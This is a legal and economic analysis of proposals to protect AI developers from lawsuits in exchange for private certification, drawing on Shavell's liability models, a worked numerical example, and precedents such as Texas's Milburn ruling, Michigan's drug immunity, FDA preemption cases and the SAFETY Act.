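Illinois's requirement is easier to apply because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run without deciding how safe an AI model should be. But a developer can promise very little, so a clean audit might show only that it followed an undemanding plan.

The objection applies at least as much to the exchange, because certification also needs a standard. If the standard misses a danger, victims can still sue under a mandate with ordinary liability, whereas SB 813's original text would have blocked their suit.

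### The industry's preference for existing standards bodies

The trade groups that opposed SB 813 in 2026 mostly wanted to leave standards to organizations that already write them for other industries. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that established bodies can bring together thousands of experts over many years. At the time, the bill proposed a seven-person state commission, whose members could not know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI.

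TechNet worried that developers would face conflicting definitions of good practice in California, Ohio and Connecticut, and asked California to follow national and international standards. Legislators later removed the commission from the bill, but the Business Software Alliance still opposed it because it would set up a separate California system while those standards were still being developed.

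The complaint about conflicting state rules is a good argument for a federal law but, as Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain in *Regulatory Markets*, a weaker one for ISO. ISO's main standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to choose its own goals, such as fairness, and then assess its effects on people, train staff and keep records. It doesn't specify how fair or safe a system has to be, so two companies could follow it faithfully and release products with very different levels of risk.

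Hadfield and Clark also object that the public has little say in such standards. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards, and outsiders usually have to buy the finished documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

Supporters of mandatory oversight accept that private engineers can handle dangers that everyone wants to prevent. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private organization, published safety standards for the steam boilers that kept exploding on riverboats, and little about the standards required a political decision. Deciding what counts as discrimination by hiring software is different, because people disagree about the goal as well as the method. By this reasoning, standards bodies could do much of the work of preventing AI catastrophes, since nobody wants an engineered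 pandemic. They could develop tests for whether a model helps people make a virus. How much risk to accept in exchange for better medicines would still be a political decision.

The larger problem may be that standards take too long to write. In May 2023, the European Union asked its standards bodies to write standards for its AI Act, and it expected them to finish in 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may release several generations in that time. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they use widely accepted standards, but the very largest can't meet its requirements simply by following those standards.

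### Small developers and the market for private regulators

A yearly audit costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Google, so a mandate could protect large developers from competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), the sponsors reply that the duties apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI, which leaves smaller companies free to build products.

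The figures mostly support them. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act would require an audit of a startup with $20 million in revenue. The federal bill would require the startup to publish reports if it trained a model above the computing threshold, but few companies that small could afford to train one.

The thresholds create a different problem, because a small developer's model can also be dangerous. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some developers could fall outside the bill altogether. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

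High thresholds also leave private regulators with few customers. Only a handful of companies are likely to have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years while earning more than $5 billion. Clark and Hadfield warned that competition between private regulators may fail when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. A private regulator with one large client can't easily afford to lose it, and the government may hesitate to revoke that regulator's license if no other is ready to take over its work. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the number and independence of private regulators. Lowering the thresholds would give private regulators more customers but also cover more of the small companies the sponsors want to spare.

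## Whether protection raises or lowers a developer's spending on safety

In economic theory, protection from lawsuits leads a developer to spend less on safety if it could pay for the harm it might cause, and can lead it to spend more if it couldn't. Without protection, a rich company would have to pay for every accident, so it gains by preventing them. A company that a single accident would bankrupt can lose only what it owns, and an offer of protection may persuade it to take precautions it would otherwise skip.

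### Where liability and regulation fall short

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, compared two ways of controlling accidents, making companies pay for the harm they cause and making them meet a safety standard in advance. A regulator can't see exactly how dangerous each company's activity is, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Liability lets each company act on what it knows about its own risks, but victims may never sue, or the company may be unable to pay them.

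In the model, a company under liability chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as safety spending x rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the company's assets. A company that is sued pays the smaller of h and y. If victims always sue and the company can always pay in full, its expected cost equals the total cost to society, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the company usually spends too little on safety. Economists call a company that can't pay in full judgment-proof.

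*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, gives a numerical example in which each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each company knows its own figure, while the regulator knows only the range. If the regulator acts alone, the best single standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, but worse when companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time.

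Shavell then combined the standard with liability, so that companies had to meet the standard and still pay for harm. When companies have $80,000 in assets and are sued frequently, the best standard falls to $70, because liability leads all but the least dangerous companies to spend more than that. When they have $60,000 and are sued infrequently, the best standard stays at $86.12 and liability doesn't increase spending. If a legislature adopted the $70 standard and also blocked lawsuits, it would lose the extra care that made the lower standard acceptable.

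In Shavell's model, regulation is compulsory, and meeting the standard gives a company no immunity from liability. The model is therefore closer to mandatory oversight with ordinary liability than to the exchange that Ball and Fathom proposed.

A companion article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. For AI, some of these favor liability and others favor regulation. A developer probably knows its own model better than any outsider does, but a private regulator that examines many developers may learn of dangers that one developer hasn't noticed. Victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the intruder used, and so may be unable to sue its developer.

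AI companies differ greatly in their ability to pay damages. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because many providers are young companies with little money. Google, by contrast, could pay for almost any ordinary accident.

Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, added that courts can examine behavior in more detail for the same reason. An auditor who checks every developer once a year could easily miss that a manager at the home-repair company forgot one test, but the lawyers in the injured homeowner's lawsuit would concentrate on that test.

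### A worked example

Suppose again that a developer has a code-writing model, and that an intruder might use it to shut down refrigeration across a chain of food warehouses, causing $100 million of harm. Without precautions, the chance of this is 10%. A private regulator certifies developers that buy filters and monitoring, which cost $1.5 million and cut the chance to 4%. For another $1 million, the developer could also check the identity of customers who ask for hacking tools, which would cut the chance to 1%, but the regulator's standard doesn't require these checks.

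In this example, a developer must pay for all the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets, whether or not it was careless. A large developer has more than $100 million in assets, and a small one has $20 million. Each wants to minimize the cost of precautions plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of harm | Large developer's expected cost | Small developer's expected cost |
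|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $2m |
| Certified package | $1.5m | 4% | $5.5m | $2.3m |
| Package and identity checks | $2.5m | 1% | $3.5m | $2.7m |

Under full liability, the large developer buys everything. The small one buys nothing because the package, which would prevent $6 million of expected harm, would save it only $1.2 million in expected damages, less than the package costs.

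Now suppose certification blocks every lawsuit. Both developers buy the package, because $1.5 million is less than either was paying before. Neither buys identity checks, which no longer save them anything. The large developer's risk rises from 1% to 4%, and the small one's falls from 10% to 4%.

Full protection raises the total cost to society of precautions and harm by $2 million for each large developer and lowers it by $4.5 million for each small one. If every developer were one of these two kinds, full protection would be better than liability alone when more than about 31% of them were small.

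Under liability, the warehouse owners at risk from the small developer face $10 million of expected harm and can expect to recover $2 million of it. Under full protection they face $4 million and recover nothing, so as a group they are better off without the right to sue. Those at risk from the large developer are worse off under full protection, because they bear $4 million of expected harm themselves, whereas under liability they would have recovered everything.

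#### A presumption instead of full protection

A presumption that plaintiffs sometimes overcome lies between these cases. In Shavell's formula, q becomes the chance that they overcome it. Identity checks prevent $3 million of expected harm from a certified large developer, which would otherwise expect to pay a share q of it. The checks cost $1 million, so the developer buys them if q is above 1/3. The small developer's expected costs are $2 million outside the system and $1.5 million plus $0.8q million inside it, so it joins if q is below 0.625. If q is between 1/3 and 0.625, the large developer still buys everything and the small one still buys the package.

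The next table gives the chance of harm for developers with different assets. The presumption in the fourth column fails half the time. In the last column, the law requires the package and does not change liability.

| Developer's assets | Full liability | Full protection | Presumption | Compulsory package with full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| $20m | 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
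| $30m | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| $50m | 1% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| $100m or more | 1% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Full protection improves safety only when a developer has between $15 million and $25 million in assets. A poorer developer has so little to lose that even full immunity isn't worth $1.5 million to it. A developer with more than about $33 million would have bought identity checks under liability, even though it could pay for only a third of the harm.

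The compulsory package does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, which fits Shavell's argument for using both methods together. But this assumes that the state can enforce the requirement and that the poorest developers stay in business. Expected costs for the developer with $10 million would rise from $1 million to $1.9 million.

The presumption works well only if q falls in the right range, and legislators can't choose q directly. SB 813's original defense put q close to zero. The May 2025 version probably put it close to 1 for careless developers, since evidence of carelessness would have removed the presumption. Ohio's HB 628 makes q depend mostly on whether the developer kept its promises to the private regulator. A developer that never promised identity checks would have little reason to pay for them, because it would be nearly immune if it kept the promises it did make.

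#### Bigger disasters

The result in the example depends on how large the harm is compared with the developer's assets. The small developer's assets would cover only a fifth of the harm it could cause. Even one of the world's richest companies could not pay for all the harm from a big enough catastrophe, which is why Weil would add punitive damages after near misses.

Protection therefore weakens incentives most for ordinary accidents, which large developers can pay for, and least for catastrophes. This counts against Ball's suggested option of giving full protection only for smaller incidents. Under the model, it would be better to keep lawsuits for harm that developers can pay for, and to offer protection in exchange for oversight where lawsuits deter little. A legislature might still prefer Ball's version, because immunity would be hard to defend to the victims of a disaster.

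### Other incentives the example leaves out

Damages don't always cover the whole harm, although the example assumes they do. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers deaths and serious injuries, for which money compensates victims only partly, and finds that combining regulation with liability may be best in such cases. If courts awarded only 30% of the true harm, the large developer would adopt only the package even under full liability, because identity checks would cost it $1 million and save it $900,000. Protection would then not make it less careful, but victims would still lose their compensation.

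Customers can also pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. If the businesses using the code-writing model were liable for the harm, identity checks would save them up to $3 million in expected damages. They could pay the developer $1.5 million extra to add them, and both sides would gain even if the developer were immune from liability.

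This works only if the customers remain liable, can pay, and can tell which model is safer. SB 813's original defense and HB 628's presumption would remove much of the customers' reason to pay for a safer model, because deployers could probably use those protections too. The May 2025 version of SB 813 would have kept that reason.

A presumption and a lack of money also affect precautions in different ways. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier work had not distinguished the incentives of a company that escapes suit from those of one that can't pay. Suppose a developer could install a switch that quickly cuts off an intruder, reducing the damage from $100 million to $60 million. A rich developer whose victims overcome a presumption half the time would save an average of $20 million per incident. A developer with only $50 million in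 assets would save nothing, because it would lose the full $50 million with or without the switch. A private regulator may therefore need to give special attention to damage-limiting measures at developers that couldn't pay for the harm they cause.

#### Insurance for developers that can't pay

Compulsory liability insurance, which Shavell (1986) considered in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, is another way to get the small developer to spend more on safety. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 million and the insurer could see its precautions, a fair premium would be $10 million with no precautions, $4 million with the package and $1 million with every precaution. The developer would take every precaution, at a total cost of $3.5 million including the premium, and victims would receive full compensation.

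If the insurer couldn't see a developer's precautions, it would charge the same premium whatever the developer did, and the developer would have no reason to spend money on them. A developer with $50 million would be less careful than it was without insurance, when it at least risked its own money. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance therefore depends on insurers being able to judge an AI developer's precautions, which is close to what private regulators would have to do.

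Another option is to admit only companies with enough assets. In the example, a minimum of $34 million would lead every remaining developer to buy identity checks. Shavell objected, however, that such rules exclude companies that could pay the expected cost of accidents but not the cost of the worst one. A startup willing to spend $3.5 million on precautions and insurance would have to close.

### If only careless developers are liable

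According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), US courts use the Hand formula to decide what care is reasonable in negligence cases. The formula compares the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would prevent. A court applying it correctly would require identity checks that cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm.

The large developer would then buy everything for $2.5 million and pay no damages. The small developer would still buy nothing, because $2.5 million is more than the $2 million it expects to lose. Full protection would move both to 4%, as before.

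Negligence does reach some developers that strict liability misses. As Shavell explained in 1986, a careful company escapes liability entirely under negligence, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. In the example, a developer needs just over $25 million to find it worthwhile to buy everything under negligence, compared with about $33 million under strict liability. (Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money, because the two rules then affect the company's ability to pay differently.)

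A presumption also works over a wider range of q under negligence. If a certified developer can be held liable only for skipping identity checks, buying them removes its remaining liability. The large developer then buys them when q is above 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the small developer's limit stays at 0.625.

The result changes if courts require only the usual precautions, as Weil expects. If juries treated the certified package as reasonable care, the large developer would buy that package and nothing more, even without a shield. The small developer would buy it too, because spending $1.5 million would spare it $2 million in expected damages. A clear court rule would then have the same effect on safety as full protection. The shield makes a careful developer less safe only if courts would have required more than the private regulator does.

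#### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Developers can't yet predict what juries will consider reasonable in AI cases. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that such uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little.

Suppose the large developer has bought every safety measure but still sees a 60% chance that a jury would call it careless after an accident. Its expected damages are $600,000. It would gain by spending $500,000 on paperwork that was sure to persuade the jury it had been careful, even if the paperwork prevented no accidents. Supporters of protection worry about this kind of waste.

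Now suppose juries are so erratic that the developer would lose 30% of the time whatever it did. Identity checks would save it only 30% of $3 million, or $900,000, so it wouldn't buy them. Erratic courts weaken the developer's incentive to spend on safety in the same way as a presumption that plaintiffs overcome 30% of the time.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) developed this analysis further. A 1987 version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen) shows that a company tends to take too much care when it is only slightly unsure what courts will require, because a little more care makes it much more likely to win in court. When it is very unsure, a little more care barely changes its chances, so it tends to take too little. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology with few precedents.

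Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) recommended a minimum safety standard when uncertainty leads companies to take too little care. Companies would know that no court would accept less than the minimum, and many would exceed it in case a jury wanted more, so the best minimum is lower than the level of care that society wants. If companies are already taking too much care, adding a minimum makes the waste worse. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed a further assumption and completed the argument.

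Liability law for AI looks more like the genetic engineering case than like car accidents. If so, uncertainty is a good argument for standards but a weaker one for liability protection. The recommended minimum standard is below the ideal because companies still fear lawsuits, and if they were protected from lawsuits, they would do no more than the minimum. The case for protection is stronger if developers are already wasting money on precautions meant mainly to impress juries. Even then, Calfee and Craswell suggested lowering damages or relaxing the legal standard, either of which would leave victims with a claim.

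### If the standard is low or out of date

Full protection need not make the large developer less safe. It would pay up to $3.5 million to avoid liability, so a private regulator could require both the package and identity checks, at a total of $2.5 million, and still save it $1 million. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. But the small developer would turn down that certificate and go back to buying nothing. The regulator could offer a basic certificate to small developers and a stricter one to large ones, if it could tell how much each could afford to pay in damages.

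The private regulator would also have to keep the standard up to date. Suppose intruders learn to get around the filters, so that the package cuts the risk only from 10% to 8%. A new $1 million tool, used with the package, would cut it to 2%. Under full liability, the large developer buys both, but under full protection it buys only the old package, and the risk stays at 8% until the regulator updates the standard. The gap between the risk under full protection and the risk under full liability grows from three percentage points to six.

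The small developer still joins for $1.5 million, but its package now prevents only $2 million of expected harm. If intruders learned to defeat the filters completely, the small developer would pay for a certificate that prevented no harm, and its victims would lose their claim to its assets.

An outdated standard also changes which presumptions work. The large developer now buys the new tool if q is above 1/6, because the tool prevents more harm than identity checks did. The small developer joins only if q is below about 0.31, because it is more likely to face a lawsuit even after buying the package. A presumption that fails half the time, which worked for both developers when the standard was current, would keep the small developer from joining.

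A standard can be too low from the start. If a certificate cost $300,000 and cut the risk only to 9%, almost every developer would seek it to get full protection, and the large developer's risk would rise from 1% to 9%. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines a related danger in a model where one company builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists adapt it. A weak minimum that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no minimum, because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the specialists.

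Private regulators will also make mistakes about individual products. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models the certification of AI agents, concludes that some unsafe agents will pass, so the law needs to provide for monitoring, liability and suspension after certification. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a legislature that makes certification an affirmative defense could lock in a standard that is premature or slow to update.

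### If liability keeps a useful model off the market

The example so far assumes that the developer will release its model regardless of the law. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) drops that assumption and makes the strongest theoretical case for full protection. In the paper's model, courts sometimes punish companies that did nothing wrong, and companies receive only part of the benefit their products bring to society. Companies therefore never release some useful products, because the risk of lawsuits outweighs their share of the benefit.

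Suppose a developer would earn $3 million from a model before paying for precautions and damages, while society would gain $12 million. Under full liability, the large developer's lowest possible cost is $3.5 million, so it doesn't release the model. Under full protection, it spends $1.5 million and releases the model. Society gains $12 million and loses $5.5 million in precautions and expected harm, a net gain of $6.5 million. If society's gain before these losses were only $5 million, protection would lead the developer to release a model whose costs to society exceeded its benefits.

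Schwartzstein and Shleifer found that full protection is best only when a product is so valuable that society benefits even if its maker is careless. Otherwise, complying with the standard should reduce the damages a company owes but not eliminate them. They thought some medicines might be valuable enough, but not cars or airplanes. Their model leaves out companies that can't pay for the harm they cause.

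An AI model that speeds up medical research might meet their condition, since patients could gain far more than the developer earns, but a model whose careless release could cause a catastrophe probably would not. Competition could also make early releases worth more to a company than to society, if each release pushes rivals to cut their own testing short. In that case, encouraging more releases would be a drawback of protection.

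## Older laws that protect those who meet a safety standard

Legislatures protected companies that met safety standards long before anyone suggested doing so for AI. Such laws have covered cars, drugs, vaccines, airport scanners and nuclear plants. They are exceptions to the general rule in American law that meeting a standard helps a defendant but seldom ends the case.

### The ordinary rule

Suppose a regulation requires space heaters to switch off within five seconds of tipping over. A heater without such a switch is defective with respect to tip-over fires, and a person burned in one of those fires doesn't need to prove anything else about its design. But a manufacturer that installs the switch can still lose in court. The injured person might show that a one-second switch costs a few cents more and would have prevented the fire, or that the fire started in the cord, which the regulation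 doesn't cover.

Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Jurors may consider compliance, but they can still find a compliant product defective. The Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) has a matching rule for carelessness, called negligence per se, on which some of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI rely.

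Critics of the tort system had asked for compliance with safety standards to carry more weight, but the drafters declined, according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2005) still complained that many states let juries disregard compliance. The usual justification is that government standards are minimums, which a regulator may have written years ago for typical products without knowing what the manufacturer knows about its own product.

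That justification is weaker if the agency has already considered the plaintiff's argument. Suppose the agency rejected one-second switches because they kept turning heaters off on uneven floors. A jury that demanded such a switch would be overruling the agency. Geistfeld (2023) argues that courts tend to follow the policy decision behind a statute or regulation when it bears on the claim before them. Geistfeld thinks this explains why breaking a safety law counts as negligence, why compliance is sometimes a defense, and why federal regulation sometimes displaces state tort law.

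SB 813 as signed follows the ordinary rule because it makes an audit relevant but not conclusive. Its earlier versions and Ohio's HB 628 are closer to the exceptions.

### Compliant products in Texas

In 2003, Texas legislators created a presumption that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met a mandatory federal standard governing the risk that caused the harm. A plaintiff can overcome it by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. The presumption doesn't cover manufacturing flaws, according to FindLaw's *Compliance with Government Standards*.

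The Texas Supreme Court made the presumption very strong in June 2024, in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. Justice Lehrmann wrote for the majority. Milburn, who was 23, had taken an Uber in Dallas and sat in the middle of the back row of a Honda Odyssey. The seat belt there comes down from the ceiling, and its lower end detaches so that the seat can fold into the floor. The lower end was detached that night, so the belt Milburn buckled crossed her chest but not her lap. When a pickup truck hit the van, the strap caught her neck, and the injury left her quadriplegic.

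At trial, an expert cited tests in which 50 of 53 people buckled the detached belt incorrectly. The jury set damages at about $37 million and found Honda 63% responsible. The jurors agreed that the belt met the federal standard, which expressly allows this design in folding seats, but found the standard inadequate.

The supreme court threw out the verdict. Lehrmann reasoned that the presumption would have no effect if proof of a dangerous design were enough to show that the standard was inadequate. A plaintiff has to challenge the standard itself, for instance by showing that the agency never considered the danger or looked only at cost, or that new technology or injury data had made the standard obsolete. The federal highway safety agency had considered the misuse of detachable belts in 2004 and weighed it against cost and cargo space. One of Milburn's experts had not read the standard,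 and the other merely disagreed with the agency.

Devine, dissenting in *Milburn*, thought the majority's test was probably impossible to pass, which made the presumption conclusive even though the legislature had called it rebuttable. Devine preferred to let the jury decide, and pointed to Utah, where a plaintiff can overcome a similar presumption with the same proof that establishes the defect. The Utah presumption mainly signals to jurors that compliance is important.

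Similar wording can therefore give defendants nearly complete immunity in one state and only slightly influence the jury in another. Lehrmann listed ten other states with comparable presumptions, and only the Oklahoma and Kansas statutes include any directions for overcoming them. Minnesota's SF 4636 also lacks such directions.

The Texas presumption applies only if the standard governs the particular risk at issue. In an earlier case against Kia, an air bag failed to open, allegedly because of bad wiring connectors. The federal standard tested how well air bags protect people once they open, so it didn't govern the risk that one would stay shut, and Kia got no presumption. The bills in Ohio and Minnesota have a similar condition.

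The homeowner in the home-repair case might do better under a Texas-style rule than under HB 628 in one respect, because the homeowner could argue that the private regulator's standard was inadequate for not requiring tests after updates. Under HB 628, a bad standard is not a reason to set the presumption aside, since the exceptions all concern the defendant's conduct. But to challenge the standard, the homeowner would need to know how the private regulator chose it. The federal highway agency had published its reasons for allowing detachable belts, and a private regulator might not publish its own.

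### Approved drugs in Michigan

Texas also presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. Michigan went further with a 1995 law, effective in 1996, that gave drug makers and sellers immunity from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and both the drug and its label complied with that approval. The immunity did not apply if the company had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to reject the drug or withdraw its approval.

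Supporters of Michigan's law argued that lawsuits raised insurance costs and left companies with less money for research. But when drugs injured people across the country, Michigan patients could be left without compensation. Men who grew breasts on the antipsychotic Risperdal won a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while courts dismissed the Michigan plaintiffs' claims, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024).

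The immunity also blocked suits that were not about a patient's injury. Michigan's attorney general sought $20 million from Merck, alleging that it had defrauded the state's Medicaid program by misrepresenting the safety of its painkiller Vioxx. A state appeals court ruled in 2011 that the immunity barred the suit. In 2020 courts dismissed opioid claims by the attorney general and a county for the same reason. These rulings are a reason for AI bills to state explicitly that immunity does not cover state suits over deception, because a defendant can argue that a fraud claim about a dangerous product is really a product liability claim.

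Legislators had introduced at least 19 bills to amend or end the immunity, according to the Michigan Legislature's earlier analysis of the repeal. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal in December 2023, and it took effect on February 13, 2024. The State of Michigan's *Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023) quotes the repeal's sponsor, Senator Jeff Irwin, as saying that Michigan had been the only state to bar such claims. Supporters of the repeal argued that FDA officials had long seen approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection, and that lawsuits reveal side effects the agency missed.

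Opponents replied that FDA review is rigorous and that a rebuttable presumption of safety would have been a better fix. According to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*, the repeal kept caps on damages for pain and suffering and a general presumption that compliant manufacturers are not liable. That presumption may be close to what the opponents proposed.

### When federal approval overrides state law

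Congress can limit lawsuits in every state because federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Two Supreme Court decisions about medical products, made a year apart, show when federal approval preempts lawsuits under state law.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, in which reviewers spend about 1,200 hours per device on average. After approval, the manufacturer can't make a change that affects safety without the agency's permission. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that a jury verdict against an approved design would impose such a requirement, so the patient's claims failed. Patients can still sue if the company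 broke a federal requirement, for example by not building the device as approved, and state law gives them a matching claim.

Most devices go through a lighter review, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Reviewers spent about 20 hours on each device at the time of *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The Supreme Court let the lawsuit in that case go ahead, partly because the review compared a new device with an older one and did not establish that the new device was safe.

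In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug that reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but didn't rule out the riskier way of injecting it. The Court upheld the verdict against Wyeth, the manufacturer. Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law by strengthening its warning without waiting for the FDA.

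An AI developer usually resembles Wyeth more than Medtronic. It can add safeguards to a certified model at any time, so it can meet a court's stricter standard without breaking any rule. It would be more like Medtronic if a private regulator had examined its design thoroughly and prohibited significant changes without a new review. Neither decision directly protects a developer certified under a state scheme, because there is no federal approval to override state tort law. But the decisions suggest that the amount of protection should depend partly on how thorough the examination was, whereas the AI bills generally give every valid certificate the same effect.

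### Deceiving the regulator

Most laws that reward approval make an exception for companies that obtained it dishonestly. *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) makes that exception hard to use when the regulator is a federal agency. Patients claimed that bone screws in their spines had injured them. They sued a consultant who had allegedly helped the manufacturer mislead the FDA by describing the screws as meant for arm and leg bones. They argued that the screws would never have reached the market without this deception.

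The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim. The FDA can investigate and punish fraud itself, and it may have reasons to use those powers sparingly. The Court also feared that companies facing such suits would send the agency far more documents than it wanted, in case a jury later decided they had left something out.

Some federal appeals courts later applied this reasoning to state laws that protect drug makers. In 2004 one court ruled that a plaintiff could use Michigan's exception for deceit only if the FDA had found that the company deceived it. Another made a similar ruling about the Texas drug presumption in 2012. A third court disagreed about Michigan's exception in 2006, and the Supreme Court split 4–4 when it reviewed that decision. So in much of the country, a patient with good evidence that a company lied to the FDA may still lose because the agency never made a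 finding of deceit, which it seldom does.

*Buckman* should not block the exceptions in HB 628 for misleading a private regulator. The Court was concerned with the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates, but an Ohio developer would deal with a private organization licensed by the state. If the home-repair company had lied about its tests, the homeowner could try to prove it from the certification file, whether or not the private regulator had complained.

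A federal licensing system like the FRONTIER Act's could change this. Suppose a state protected developers that had passed the federal review unless they had misled the reviewer. A developer could then argue that only the reviewer or the Commerce Department may decide whether it misled the reviewer. It isn't clear that courts would extend *Buckman* to a private organization, but Congress could avoid the dispute by letting injured people prove the deception themselves.

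The Court's worry about paperwork does apply to private regulators. If a developer can lose its protection by failing to disclose a risk, it has a reason to disclose everything, including thousands of trivial test results. A private regulator would have to specify what it wants to see, or it could miss important warnings.

### Four statutory bargains

Congress and the Ohio legislature have also passed laws designed to give an industry protection in exchange for something it does. The four laws below differ most in what happens to the victims.

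| Law | Who judges compliance | Main protection | Claims that survive | Who pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Department of Homeland Security, in advance | Cap on damages; certified products also get a presumption of dismissal | Claims below the cap; for certified products, cases of fraud or willful misconduct in the application | The seller's insurer, or nobody if the case is dismissed |
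| Ohio cybersecurity law (2018) | A court, after a data breach | Complete defense to tort claims over weak security | Contract claims; claims against businesses that didn't follow a framework | Nobody, if the defense succeeds |
| Vaccine injury law (1986) | FDA, when it licenses the vaccine | Claims go to a federal program first; no liability for design | Errors in manufacture; some claims over warnings | A fund paid for by a tax on vaccines |
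| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when it licenses the plant | Cap on total damages from an accident | Claims up to the cap | The plant's insurer, then all reactor operators |

#### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared ruinous lawsuits if a security product failed to stop another attack. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the program, described it in its final rule as a tool for expanding "the creation, proliferation and use" of anti-terrorism technology (DHS (2006)).

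A company applies to DHS for one of two main levels of protection. Designation caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry. It also rules out punitive damages, and courts subtract whatever victims receive from their own insurance or government benefits. Certification adds a presumption that the court should dismiss the case. A lawyer quoted in American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* gave the example of a certified X-ray machine that misses a bomb, which then damages an airplane. The manufacturer can expect dismissal even if a better machine would have found the bomb.

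Under the U.S. Code (2023), plaintiffs can overcome this presumption only with evidence that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when giving information to DHS. DHS guidance, as quoted by the lawyer Frederick Benson and a co-author, narrows this further to a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the government". Carelessness in filling out the application or making the machine would not be enough.

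The insurance requirement partly makes up for this. DHS considers the technology and the seller's existing coverage when it sets the required amount (DHS, 2005). It can't require so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. If a designated product fails, victims can claim against the seller's insurance, though it may cover only part of the losses from a disaster. If the product is also certified and the court dismisses the case, they get nothing from the seller.

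DHS also considers whether a company could deploy its technology without the protection, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*. This keeps the government from giving up victims' claims for a product that would have reached the market anyway.

Companies have used the program steadily. DHS approved 67 technologies in 2007 and 65 in 2008, bringing the total to 240 by the end of that year (FCW, *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act*, 2009). The total later passed 1,000. Many approvals are for ordinary security work rather than new inventions. In February 2026, for instance, DHS approved a company's unarmed guard service until 2031 (DHS, *Approved Technologies*).

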